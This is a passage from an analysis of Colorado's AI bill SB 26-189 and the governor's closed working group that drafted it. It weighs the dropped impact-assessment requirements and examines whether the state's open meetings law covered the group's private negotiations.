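Jim Samuel, who studies AI at Rutgers University, defended the bill's approach. He argued that AI will always contain some bias because the people behind the data are biased, and that adjusting the data would have unintended consequences. He preferred to give consumers transparency and education. This is a good argument against demanding a perfectly fair system but a weaker one against impact assessments, because a vendor can find out that its résumé software scores applicants over fifty far below younger ones even if the software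 can never be perfect.

This reveals little about the closed meetings. Olaizola Rosenblat was responding to Rodriguez's decision in the legislature not to put the assessments back into the bill. An open process can also produce a weak law. Rodriguez's April 2025 bill, which had a public hearing, had already dropped the duty of reasonable care, so that duty was probably at risk no matter who negotiated.

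The argument that the process mattered is stronger for impact assessments. Phil Weiser's testimony on the April 2025 bill was about who should write them, not whether anyone should. The August 2025 bill would have made vendors analyze how their software might break the law. The working group's framework requires neither impact assessments nor this analysis. A group with different members, or one that met in public, might have kept some version of these requirements. But both 2025 bills failed, so they do not show that any version could have passed.

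The group's deal also limited what legislators could do afterward, since Rodriguez gave up on the assessments for fear of breaking the coalition. Outsiders would need the earlier drafts to judge whether consumer members traded the assessments for something they valued more, such as human review, or never had a real chance of keeping them. Without those drafts, the law's weakness is mainly a reason to criticize the bargain and only a slight reason to criticize how the members reached it.

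### Whether the open meetings law applied

Colorado's open meetings law began as a citizen initiative in 1972. It declares that the making of public policy "may not be conducted in secret." Its main duties fall on any "state public body", which the Colorado General Assembly's *2024 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2024) defines in two parts:

- **Bodies of the state.** These are boards, committees, commissions and other "advisory, policy-making, rule-making, decision-making, or formally constituted" bodies of a state agency, a state authority, the governing board of a state university or the legislature.
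- **Bodies with delegated power.** These are public or private entities to which the state or one of its officials has delegated "a governmental decision-making function".

The definition of a state public body leaves out administrative staff. A state public body must open meetings of two or more members to the public and keep minutes. It must also give notice of meetings at which it will adopt a position or expects most of its members to attend, and it cannot adopt a policy by secret ballot. It can close a meeting to discuss certain topics, such as property deals, legal advice and security arrangements, but not to negotiate a bill. If the law had covered Polis's group, the members could not simply have voted to negotiate the bill in private.

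Colorado's open meetings law covers task forces that the legislature creates, according to the Colorado Department of Education's *State Task Forces and the Colorado Open Meetings Law*. Legislators sometimes state this in the statute itself. Barry (2024) quotes one example in *Open Meetings Law*, a presentation for a working group on school funding whose meetings were expressly put under the law. Calling a body a "working group" therefore does not exempt it, and who created it and for what purpose matter more.

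Because Polis created his group with a letter, its status is harder to determine. It was not a body of the legislature. It could have been an advisory body of a state agency only if the governor's office counts as an agency here, and the definition does not mention the governor. Polis also does not seem to have delegated any decision to the members, who could only recommend a draft.

Guides to the law differ in emphasis. The *Guide to Colorado's Open Records and Open Meetings Laws* from the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition lists advisory bodies among those that must meet in public. In the *Open Government Guide*, Zansberg, Kelley and Szewczyk apply the delegation test to advisory boards and conclude that a body outside the definition may close its meetings.

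A 2004 Colorado Supreme Court ruling also seems to favor the state. The court held that for the open meetings law to apply, a meeting must have a real connection to the policy-making powers of the public body that holds or attends it. The Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Open Meetings Law* (2018), a memo by the legislature's lawyers, notes that such a connection exists if the body discusses a pending measure and later "rubber stamps" it. The legislature neither held nor attended the working group's meetings, although a critic could argue that legislators came close to rubber-stamping the group's draft.

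In the other ruling, from 2012, the Colorado Court of Appeals held that a state commission does not make policy when it gives input on proposed legislation, because passing laws is up to the legislature and the governor. The working group's whole task was to propose legislation. A challenger would probably answer that the governor convened the group and, as the court noted, shares the power to pass laws.

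Titone wrote that legislators stayed out of the group because of the open meetings law. A 2024 amendment makes it less certain that their presence would have required the group to meet in public. For the legislature, "public business" now means mainly introduced bills, certain drafts before a quorum of a committee, and other matters before a committee. Two legislators discussing an unintroduced draft in the governor's group might not have triggered the law, but leaving them out avoided a dispute over whether it applied.

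The most similar pending dispute is a lawsuit over the Energy and Carbon Management Commission's working group on rare plants and invertebrates. According to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, the commission's chair, Jeff Robbins, said the law did not apply because the group included only one commissioner and made no decisions. Brad Klafehn of the Colorado Native Plant Society, who sued, argues that the law covers exactly this kind of formally constituted advisory group. If he wins, a challenge to a governor's group would be stronger but not certain to succeed, because it is easier to show that a commission's advisers belong to a state agency than that a governor's do. No ruling in the case seems to be public.

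Nobody seems to have filed a complaint or lawsuit over the AI working group's meetings, and no court is known to have considered whether they broke the law. A lawsuit now would probably not undo SB 26-189. A court can invalidate formal action that a public body takes illegally, but the group only made a recommendation, and legislators passed the bill in public votes.

A request to the governor's office under the state's open records act might reveal more about the negotiations. Anyone can file one without giving a reason, and the office would normally have three working days to respond, or ten in some cases. If Polis's staff kept the earlier drafts or a tally of the March vote, those records could show which concessions the members traded. The office might refuse by arguing that disclosure would discourage frank discussion, as the energy commission did when it withheld a draft report. Papers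 held only by the members or by Berrick Abramson's firm would be harder to get, unless the state had a contractual right to them and used them for a public purpose. No one seems to have published the results of such a request.
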